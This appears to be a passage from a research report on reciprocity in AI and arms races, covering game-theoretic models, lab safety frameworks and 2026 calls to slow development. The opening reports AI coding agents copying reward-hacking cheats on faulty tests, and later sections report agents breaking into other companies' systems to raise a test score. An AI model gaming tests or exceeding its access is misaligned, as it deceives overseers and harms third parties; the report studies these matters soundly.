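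Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Not all Claude models are this resistant. As Vaid notes, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. They also found that agents built on small open models could pass cheating on to stronger ones.

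The habit did not always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The spread of unsafe behaviour is harder to measure outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where AI agents shared ways to cheat on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some might have cheated without it. The data from races between people present the same problem, because some players habitually chose Unsafe. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing what each agent saw. However,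 every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most experiments began with a planted cheat.

Imitation could also explain some of what looks like reciprocity in the race. A language model that plays Unsafe after its rival does may be defending its position, or it may be repeating a move it has just read in its prompt. To separate the two, researchers could show the model an Unsafe move by a non-rival company in a different race. A model that responds only to its rival should not be affected by that move, while one that imitates would be more likely to play Unsafe.

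## Reciprocity among states and AI companies

Researchers cannot randomise the policies of governments or AI companies to see how rivals respond, so evidence of reciprocity between real rivals has to come from their past behaviour. Cases in which one side armed, or dropped a precaution, soon after the other did are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the second side would not have done so anyway, or that it would have stopped if the first had.

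### Arms races in the data

Richardson tested his arms-race equations on the four continental powers that went to war in 1914. The table gives their military budgets in millions of pounds.

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |

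He assumed that both alliances had the same reaction coefficient, *k*, and the same restraining coefficient, *α*. Adding their two equations then gives

yearly increase in the total = (*k* − *α*) × total + a constant

Plotting the yearly increases against the total should therefore give a straight line. Richardson's four points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.73, which means reaction outweighed restraint and the race was unstable.

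Four points are very few and, more seriously, we cannot tell from the total who reacted to whom. If each alliance had ignored the other and its own spending had driven its growth at the same rate of 0.73, the total would have followed the same line. The Balkan Wars, which began in October 1912, also alarmed both alliances and may explain part of the jump in 1913.

Later researchers usually estimate a separate equation for each country, predicting its military spending from its own past spending and its rival's, and check whether including the rival's spending improves the prediction. *Arms Race Models and Econometric Applications* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2003) did this for two pairs of hostile neighbours. It found evidence that India and Pakistan reacted to each other, but little evidence that Greece and Turkey did. The result for Greece and Turkey doesn't rule out reciprocity, because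 a few decades of annual budgets are a small sample and a government may respond to a particular weapon without changing its total spending.

Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, studied diplomacy among the United States, the Soviet Union and China instead of budgets. They used event data, which are news reports of the countries' actions toward one another, each scored from hostile to cooperative. With time-series models covering much of the Cold War, they found that each country tended to continue its own earlier behaviour and to return the treatment it received. This is better evidence of reciprocity than the budget studies, because the data are more frequent and record actions aimed at a particular country. But a country risks much less by making a friendly statement than by giving up a missile, so reciprocity in diplomacy may not carry over to arms.

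### Domestic pressure and common shocks

The main alternative to reciprocity is that each side responds to pressures at home, or that both respond to the same event. *Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (Hartley and Russett, 1992) compared reciprocity with domestic pressure, using American military spending from 1965 to 1990. Changes in public opinion about the defence budget predicted later changes in spending, even after controlling for Soviet spending and the federal deficit. Soviet spending mattered more than public opinion did.

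The two explanations also overlap. If voters want a larger defence budget because they have heard about new Soviet missiles, public opinion is one of the ways one country reacts to the other.

A common shock is harder to rule out because it can produce the same timing as a reaction. Suppose a crisis leads two countries to raise their military spending by 10%, but one passes its budget a year later than the other. Neither has responded to the other, yet in a regression the slower country would appear to copy the faster one. Researchers can control for the crisis only if they know about it and can measure it.

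### Spirals and failed deterrence

Even if two states do react to each other, their reasons for reacting matter. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) contrasts two explanations of how conflicts grow. In one, the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each arms to protect itself, sees the other's arms as a sign of aggression, and arms further. Each also tends to assume that its own peaceful intentions are obvious, so it takes the other's alarm as more evidence of hostility.

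In the deterrence model, one state does want to expand, and it goes further whenever its opponent looks weak. Conflict grows because the opponent has failed to convince it that aggression would do it more harm than good. People often cite 1914 as a spiral and the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s as failed deterrence.

The two models imply opposite policies, because threats make a spiral worse while concessions encourage an aggressor. In both cases two states may arm in turn, so a government can't choose between the policies from the record alone.

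Two CAS companies in the race are in something like a spiral. A company that plays Unsafe whenever it expects to escape the consequences is closer to Jervis's aggressor, and restraint by its rival would only make it easier for that company to win.

### What AI companies have written about their rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework describing the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. All three have made some of those safeguards depend on what rivals do, but in different ways.

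In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

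In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google has since changed the framework, and in September 2026 it raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

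The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For some dangers, the two are nearly the same. For example, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry-wide recommendation for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

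The gap between the recommendation and Anthropic's own plan is larger for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to invent new weapons. For these models, the recommendation is security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, while Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers. Anthropic has made what it calls "competitor-contingent commitments" to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but it does not commit to following them alone.

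The policy also has a clause that works only towards more safety. Anthropic commits to matching a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

### How the clauses differ from CS

None of the three companies has promised to copy its rivals' lapses and recoveries as a CS company would.

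OpenAI's clause permits a response but does not require one, and the response must be smaller than the lapse that prompted it. Suppose five companies have safeguards rated 80 out of 100, and one of them drops to 30 for its own reasons. If the other four had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 31 if it met the other conditions. None could use the clause to go below 30, so one lapse could spread to the whole industry but could not set off a further decline. However, the clause does not commit them to return to 80 if the first company does.

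Anthropic's conditional commitments are more like CAS, at least for the strictest safeguards. Anthropic will adopt these once others have, but it has not promised to go first. If every company made only this commitment, none would ever adopt the stricter standard, even if all of them wanted it. Under CS, they would all start with it and keep it until one of them dropped it. The matching clause could lead Anthropic to adopt the stricter standard, but only if a rival does so first and the safeguard is not much more expensive for Anthropic.

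### Why companies want such clauses

Players using CS threaten retaliation to deter unsafe play. The companies reason instead that a safeguard achieves less when a rival lacks it. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that one company's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a disaster. If the danger is a terrorist who needs help from only one model, a second unprotected model adds little risk, because the terrorist can already use the first. If the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, and each company's failures are independent, two unprotected models create a 19% chance of at least one disaster, so the second adds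 almost as much risk as the first. The argument is therefore a stronger excuse for weak protection against misuse than for weak protection against loss of control.

Critics worry that when one company retreats from a safety commitment, others have a reason to do the same. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that had reached a dangerous threshold unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

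The change and the company's stated reason for it are both documented, but this isn't an example of tit-for-tat. Anthropic weakened its pledge because it expected rivals to defect, whereas a CS company defects only after they have. Anthropic's policy describes a situation in which one careful developer pauses while the others continue, and says that this "has not yet arisen". Expectations can do as much damage as retaliation, since two companies that each expect the other to defect will both defect even if neither has been provoked.

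### The 2026 call for a slower pace

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training and that the industry might have to pace AI development. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. They wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

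On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast to control. He also feared that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the OpenAI incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

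Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. It means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
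3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step regardless of what others do. That step does little to slow the company down, but it would let rivals check whether Anthropic keeps any later promise to slow down. The two steps that would slow development depend on other companies or governments, so Anthropic is offering to cooperate further if others do.

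The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said the same day that they agreed with the Anthropic chief's call for a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

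OpenAI later proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold for the first check or how a company would pass it.

### Did the companies respond to each other?

The order of events suggests that a common shock explains most of this agreement, rather than rivals returning one company's offer of restraint within hours. Altman had talked about pacing in July. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki six days before Amodei's essay as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Amodei cited the OpenAI incident as one of his two reasons.

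Agreeing in words is also much easier than slowing down. By the end of November, OpenAI had reported pausing training, and Anthropic had reported putting off training its next model by at least six weeks. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Neither company described its delay as a response to the other's. Better evidence of reciprocity would be a company slowing down when a rival did, without any new incident to explain it, and speeding up again when the rival did.

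Their motives are even harder to establish. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Both facts give Anthropic a commercial reason to want a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. They don't show that Amodei was insincere, because someone frightened by the technology would have made the same proposal.

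The terms Anthropic would accept are better evidence of its motives than what it says it wants. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the leader slows down alone and gives up its lead so that both companies can pace. Amodei instead presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. If Anthropic supported a plan that allowed its rivals to catch up, commercial interest would be a less likely explanation for its support.

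### Can companies copy each other's safety?

Amodei believes companies already copy each other's good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes the others to adopt it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

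This reciprocity differs from CS. A rival adopts the practice because it wants to hire the same people, so it has no reason to drop the practice when Anthropic does, unless recruits stop caring. This mechanism does little to protect safeguards that recruits never hear about or that cost more than a few good hires are worth. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and nobody has compared practices that recruits mentioned with similar ones that they didn't.

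He acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race on capabilities as well as on safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Both effects could be real, and the public record does not settle which is larger.

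### Which game is the AI race?

Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and many supporters of racing see competition between countries in the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out that view in order to reject it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They give these payoffs to a country that must decide whether to race to build it:

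| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 4 | 2 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the payoffs leave out much of the danger. Racing makes it more likely that people lose control of AI, that someone uses it to seize power, or that a country starts a war to stop its rival from winning the race. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. In their view, racing might make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but no rival is certain to race, and a country's own choices affect what its rival does.

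Adding one number to the table shows how much the outcome depends on the danger of racing. Suppose each country that races adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*. This extension is not in the paper, and the paper's payoffs are meant only as a ranking, so the exact values of *c* have no meaning.

| Cost of catastrophe, *c* | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Kind of game |
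|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Race (3.5 against 3) | Race (1 against −0.5) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | Hold back (3 against 2.5) | Race (−1 against −1.5) | Stag hunt |
| 2.5 | Hold back (3 against 1.5) | Hold back (−2.5 against −3) | Holding back dominates |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country has reason to hold back only if others threaten to punish it for racing. With the original payoffs, tit-for-tat can deter racing only if the chance of another round is at least one half. But if the first country to build AGI can dominate all the others, there is no later round in which to punish it. People who expect such a decisive victory therefore have the least reason to rely on reciprocity.

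In a stag hunt, the problem is trust, so each country needs a way to check that the other is holding back, but neither needs to threaten the other. Each does best by copying the other, though a false alarm can start a race that neither wants. Anthropic's conditional commitments make sense in this game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a company confident of its rivals' restraint would have a reason to break its promise and race ahead. The experts cited by Fortune (2026) say the labs want verifiable, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once, which would help in either game.

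If holding back is better whatever the rival does, reciprocity is unnecessary and can be harmful, because a country that copies its rival would join a race it should stay out of. If both sides see little danger and large benefits from speed, the race becomes a Deadlock, and reciprocity can't help there either.

Rivals may also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose one country believes *c* is 0.5 and the other believes it is 1.5. The first will race whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it will race too, even though it would have held back against a rival that shared its view of the danger. Evidence about the danger might change the first country's mind in a way that retaliation won't.

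## Changing the payoffs: penalties, monitoring, liability and prize sharing

Making racing less profitable may stop a company that sees little danger in it, even though a rival's worry won't. Penalties and liability raise the cost of an Unsafe move, and monitoring makes detection more likely. Speed limits reduce the progress a company gains from the move, and prize sharing reduces the value of that progress. Any of these could discourage the first Unsafe move between two safe companies, or give companies in a lock-in a reason to leave it.

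### A fine for each Unsafe move

Suppose a regulator charges a company a fixed fine for every Unsafe move, payable even if the company later has a setback. The table gives the smallest fine, in points, that changes the equilibria among the four strategies in the experimental race. The figures follow from the rules of the race, averaged over race lengths, and do not appear in the paper.

| Maximum risk | Makes mutual CS an equilibrium | Stops mutual CAS being one | Stops mutual AU being one |
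|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | No fine needed | No fine needed | 1.7 |

At a maximum risk of 0.6, a fine of 1 point is enough to protect mutual CS, although an Unsafe move immediately earns a company 1.4 more than a Safe one. Retaliation provides most of the deterrence. A CAS company facing CS gets caught in an echo and pays the fine almost five times on average, which lowers its expected payoff from 61.6 to about 56.8, below the 59 from staying safe. Against an AS rival, which never retaliates, a single Unsafe move gains about 43 points, so the fine would have to be about that large to deter it.

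The same small fine helps two CAS companies escape their lock-in, because either now gains by opening its next race with Safe. It does not help two AU companies, because one that switched to CS would still play Unsafe in every round but the first, so it would lose the race and avoid only one fine. Mutual AU ends when the fine exceeds 2.4, because a company would then rather play Safe throughout and lose the race.

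A rival that plays Unsafe only in round 5 is harder to deter, because at the same risk level it gains about 5 points against a CS company.

These calculations assume that companies respond to expected costs. People in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han played Unsafe just as often at a maximum risk of 0.9 as at 0.6, which casts doubt on penalties that work through a possible future loss. An immediate fine might work better, but nobody has tested one in this race.

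### Monitoring

In the 2019 race model by Han and colleagues, monitors catch each Unsafe move with some probability. A company they catch earns nothing that round, but stays in the race and can still win the prize. The table shows the level of maximum risk above which AS is risk-dominant over AU, calculated from the model's payoffs. The short race has 100 rounds and a prize of 10,000, while the prize in the very long race is negligible.

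| Chance of detection per round | Short race | Very long race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.775 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.772 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.768 | Any risk |
| 100% | 0.760 | Any risk |

In the short race, even certain detection has little effect if a company that is caught loses only a few points per round and keeps a prize worth 10,000. Disqualification has a much larger effect. At a maximum risk of 0.6, AS becomes risk-dominant once an AU company has a 44% chance of being disqualified and losing its prize. An AU company finishes in about 67 rounds, so monitors would need to catch only 0.9% of its Unsafe moves to reach that chance.

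Monitoring also changes which safe strategy does best. A CS company copies an AU rival's Unsafe moves, so it risks being caught too. In a very long race, once monitors catch more than about 43% of Unsafe moves, AS earns more than CS against AU, so a safe company does better not to retaliate.

Monitoring without a penalty helps only if rivals respond to what they learn. It can discourage a first Unsafe move that a rival would otherwise have missed, but it does little for companies already in a lock-in, since each already knows what the other is doing.

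### Speed limits

A speed limit does little to slow the race when any lead wins the whole prize. In a short race, AS is risk-dominant over AU above a maximum risk of 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of Unsafe work relative to Safe work. Cutting *s* from 1.5 to 1.1 removes four fifths of the speed advantage but lowers the threshold only from 0.78 to 0.70, and at *s* = 1.01 it is still 0.67.

The speed limit also widens the dilemma zone, the range in which mutual Safe play is better for both companies but Unsafe play spreads, from 0.33–0.78 to 0.09–0.70. The lower bound is 1 − 1/*s*, which falls as the speed limit reduces *s*. Unsafe work now brings almost no benefit when both companies do it, but a company that does it alone still wins the race.

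If the limit makes the two speeds exactly equal, an AU company can no longer win by being Unsafe, and in a short race any setback risk is enough to favour AS. Such a limit can therefore prevent the first Unsafe move and remove the reason for a lock-in. A limit that leaves a small speed advantage does neither over most of the dilemma zone.

Real races also involve luck. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a contest in which arriving earlier raises a company's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Under that assumption, even a partial speed limit reduces the reward for racing.

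### Sharing the prize

Prize sharing makes a small lead less valuable without changing anyone's speed. Suppose the winner of a short race gives the loser a share σ of the prize, and neither gets anything if the winner has a setback. Suppose also that the race ends when the winner finishes and that the round payoffs are too small to matter.

Let *B* be the prize and *W* the number of rounds a Safe company needs. AS still earns *B*/2*W* per round against itself, but it now also earns (1 − *p*)σ*sB*/*W* against AU. AU earns (1 − *p*)(1 − σ)*sB*/*W* against AS and (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* against itself. AS is therefore risk-dominant when

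*p* > 1 − 1/[(3 − 4σ)*s*]

| Loser's share of the prize | Threshold at speed 1.5 | Threshold at speed 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.09 |

With an equal split, the threshold is 1 − 1/*s*, the point where mutual safety becomes better for both companies, so the dilemma zone disappears at any speed. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize at a speed of 1.5 has a slightly larger effect than the speed limit of 1.1 alone.

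An equal split also works in the experimental race at a maximum risk of 0.6. Against a CS rival, AU's expected payoff falls from 47.4 to 27.4 and CAS's from 61.6 to about 43, both below the 59 from staying safe. Against an AU rival, CS now earns 36.6 and AU earns 27.2, so a company does better by leaving mutual Unsafe play even if its rival stays. This second result depends on losers being exempt from setbacks. If losers could have setbacks too, the best alternative to AU would be AS, which would earn 25.4, slightly less than AU, so the lock-in would remain.

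Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, because the prize and the rules of competition were the same for everyone. Running the same race with the prize split equally would test it directly.

### Sanctions and rewards between companies

Companies can also change each other's payoffs without a regulator. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added two strategies to the short race. Both always play Safe. One slows down a rival that played Unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. The other speeds up a rival that played Safe, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the company that takes it.

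The sanctioning strategy retaliates like CS, but without playing Unsafe. If two sanctioning companies are both playing Safe and one plays Unsafe by mistake, the other slows it down for a round and both carry on playing Safe, so the mistake doesn't set off further retaliation.

The simulations used populations of 100 companies, with an Unsafe speed of 1.5. When a sanction slows both companies equally, the formula behind the study gives these thresholds:

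| Speed each company loses | Sanctioning beats AU above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

A loss of 1.5 stops both companies, so nobody wins the prize. The smaller sanctions look effective mainly because the model uses earnings per round, which fall when the AU company takes longer to win the same prize. If companies compared their total earnings from a race, equal slowdowns would have almost no effect unless they were large enough to stop the AU company.

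A sanction that slows the rival much more than the company imposing it can let the safe company win. If the safe company gives up 0.2 of its speed to take 1 from its rival, it moves at 0.8 and the AU company at 0.5. Sanctioning then beats AU even when there is no setback risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. At a maximum risk of 0.1, two AU companies in their model earn 35% more than two safe ones, so a sanction that drives out AU makes the companies poorer.

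Rewards do not have this problem, because companies that accept rewards without giving any soon replace those that give them. In the low-risk zone, AU then takes over again. In the dilemma zone, this replacement makes rewards less reliable. They reduced Unsafe play more than sanctions did only when giving a reward slowed the giver considerably and sped up the recipient even more. If a reward lowers the giver's speed by 1.5 and raises the recipient's by 3, the rewarding strategy beats AU when the maximum risk is above 0.44.

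Sanctions have a similar weakness. AS can replace sanctioning companies by chance, just as it can replace CS, and AU can then return. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

### Companies with many rivals

These models assume that every company competes with every other equally often. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed companies that used AS or AU on networks, where each raced against its neighbours and copied successful ones. In a grid of 1,024 companies with four neighbours each, the results hardly differed from those in a fully mixed population. The results did change in networks of 1,000 companies where most had few links and a handful, called hubs, had very many. The simulations covered 10 networks of each type, with 25 runs on each.

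In short races on these uneven networks, safe play survived at much lower risk levels. The hubs tended to become safe first, and others copied them. The benefit depended on measuring a company's success as the total from all its races, and it largely disappeared when the simulation divided that total by the number of rivals. Hubs are influential because they compete in more races and so earn more.

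Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some companies play Safe permanently, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. In short races at a maximum risk of 0.5, converting the hubs sharply reduced Unsafe play among the other companies. In very long races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone play Safe. In a fully mixed population, converting 10% of companies had very little effect.

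Supervising only a few central companies could work in an industry where a large company competes in dozens of markets and smaller ones imitate it. It is less promising at the frontier of AI, where a few companies all compete with one another, which is closer to the fully mixed case. The simulations also leave out CS and CAS, so they show how imitation spreads safety between races but not how companies get out of a lock-in within a single race.

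### Liability for a shared disaster

In the experimental race, a setback hurts only the company that has it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident on their own, but that frontier AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. Liability matters most for those risks, because much of the harm would fall on others.

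Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the rival gets a share *S*. Otherwise, both suffer a loss *D*:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines and cancels out, so deployment begins at

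*V* = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

The size of the disaster has no effect on this threshold. The next table applies Tan's formulas to a made-up case with *I* = 10, an 80% chance of safety and nothing for the follower.

| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at which a player deploys | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Value at which the leader expects to gain | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Value at which the two together expect to gain | 62.5 | 512.5 |
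| Liability that delays deployment until both gain | 200 | 2,000 |
| Follower's share that does the same | 40% | 49% |

At values between those in the first two rows, a player deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys first.

Liability prevents the cancellation because only the leader pays it. Tan finds that the right amount is 2*D*, the combined loss of both players. Tan concedes that no company could post that much against a global catastrophe, but a smaller amount would still delay deployment. Since nobody could collect after such a catastrophe, Tan proposes that companies deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

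That proposal needs much less money than Tan's formula implies. Under the formula, the leader pays only if the system proves unsafe, which happens 20% of the time in this example. A company that deploys without a certificate would lose its deposit every time, so a deposit of 40 would delay deployment as much as a liability of 200.

### Warning shots and visible finish lines

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster would not by itself frighten companies into slowing down, as many people hope it would, because it raises the players' estimate of *D*, which cancels out. Such a warning shot could even speed up the race if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. In the example with *D* = 100, suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 75%. It deploys at a value of 6.25 instead of 12.5. If a warning shot doubles *D*, the player deploys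 at any value above zero.

A warning shot can still help if it leads governments to change the payoffs. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September. According to Gan, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed.

Tan expects verification to help early in a race and perhaps hurt late in it. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years from deployment, the leader can take its time, but if they report that the leader is about to finish, the rival may rush out an unsafe system. The experimental race has a similar weak point at round 5, the first round in which it can end. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize sharing, so that coming second is tolerable.

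Tan's model has no tit-for-tat. Each player compares deploying now with letting its rival deploy now, never with both waiting. The disaster cancels out of this comparison only because it seems equally likely either way. If one player's restraint led its rival to wait too, it would lower the chance of disaster, and the size of *D* would matter again. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, and says their model describes the choice before a race begins. Liability and prize sharing therefore matter most where companies no longer believe that rivals will return their restraint.

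### Fewer companies or a common pace

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical number, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

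This supports consolidation, as does the 2019 race model, in which the threshold for safe strategies falls from 0.94 with five companies to 0.78 with two. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk changes direction at the critical number. With few companies, extra resources can make development safer, so limiting computing power could increase the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can benefit from a credible commitment to caution, because its rivals then slow down. The rivals do so because racing is less worthwhile against a slower opponent, not to return a favour or copy a move, although their response looks like reciprocity.

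Gan is more pessimistic about restraint by one company. In an illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power each uses for capability research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, would leave the risk at 53.6%.

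Gan also estimates how much of the extra risk comes from the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap between racing and the common limit, but averaging over both orders of removal attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. That average falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. These shares are not measurements of a real race. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would race at an assumed speed. This attributes to the contest whatever the model's other forces do not explain.

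The companies in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot retaliate or fall into an echo. A common limit would still help companies that do retaliate, because it slows everyone at once. In a lock-in, no company would have to play Safe first and lose ground while waiting for the others to follow.

### When the risk is low

Any of these measures can do harm if Unsafe play is better for everyone. At a maximum risk of 0.1 in the experimental race, a fine that made two AU companies safe would leave each 2.2 points worse off. In a short race at the same risk, Han and colleagues would not intervene.

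Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) add in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition may lead companies to deploy too early, but may also lead them to deploy too late, as each waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. A penalty for going first would make this delay worse. So would splitting the prize equally, because the follower would get as much as the leader without paying to develop anything.

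As in long races, harm to outsiders weakens the case for leaving companies alone. In the experimental race, the gain of 2.2 points disappears if each setback does 22 points of harm to outsiders, about a third of what the company loses. A regulator would need to know how likely a setback is and who bears the damage, and it may know neither when a technology is new.

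## Ending the cycle through commitments, forgiveness and repayment

Companies can also change how they respond to each other, even if nobody changes the payoffs. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting after a single mistake, and game theorists have proposed several rules that stop this cycle. In some, the victim forgives the mistake, and in others the offender makes up for it.

### Rules for recovering from a mistake

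Generous tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move but lets some defections go unpunished. Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who was at fault. If only one player defects, the victim defects until the offender cooperates. The offender does not retaliate and keeps trying to cooperate until it carries out a cooperative move. Both then return to cooperation.

A player using win-stay, lose-shift changes moves only after a low payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating if both players made the same move in the last round and defecting if they made different moves.

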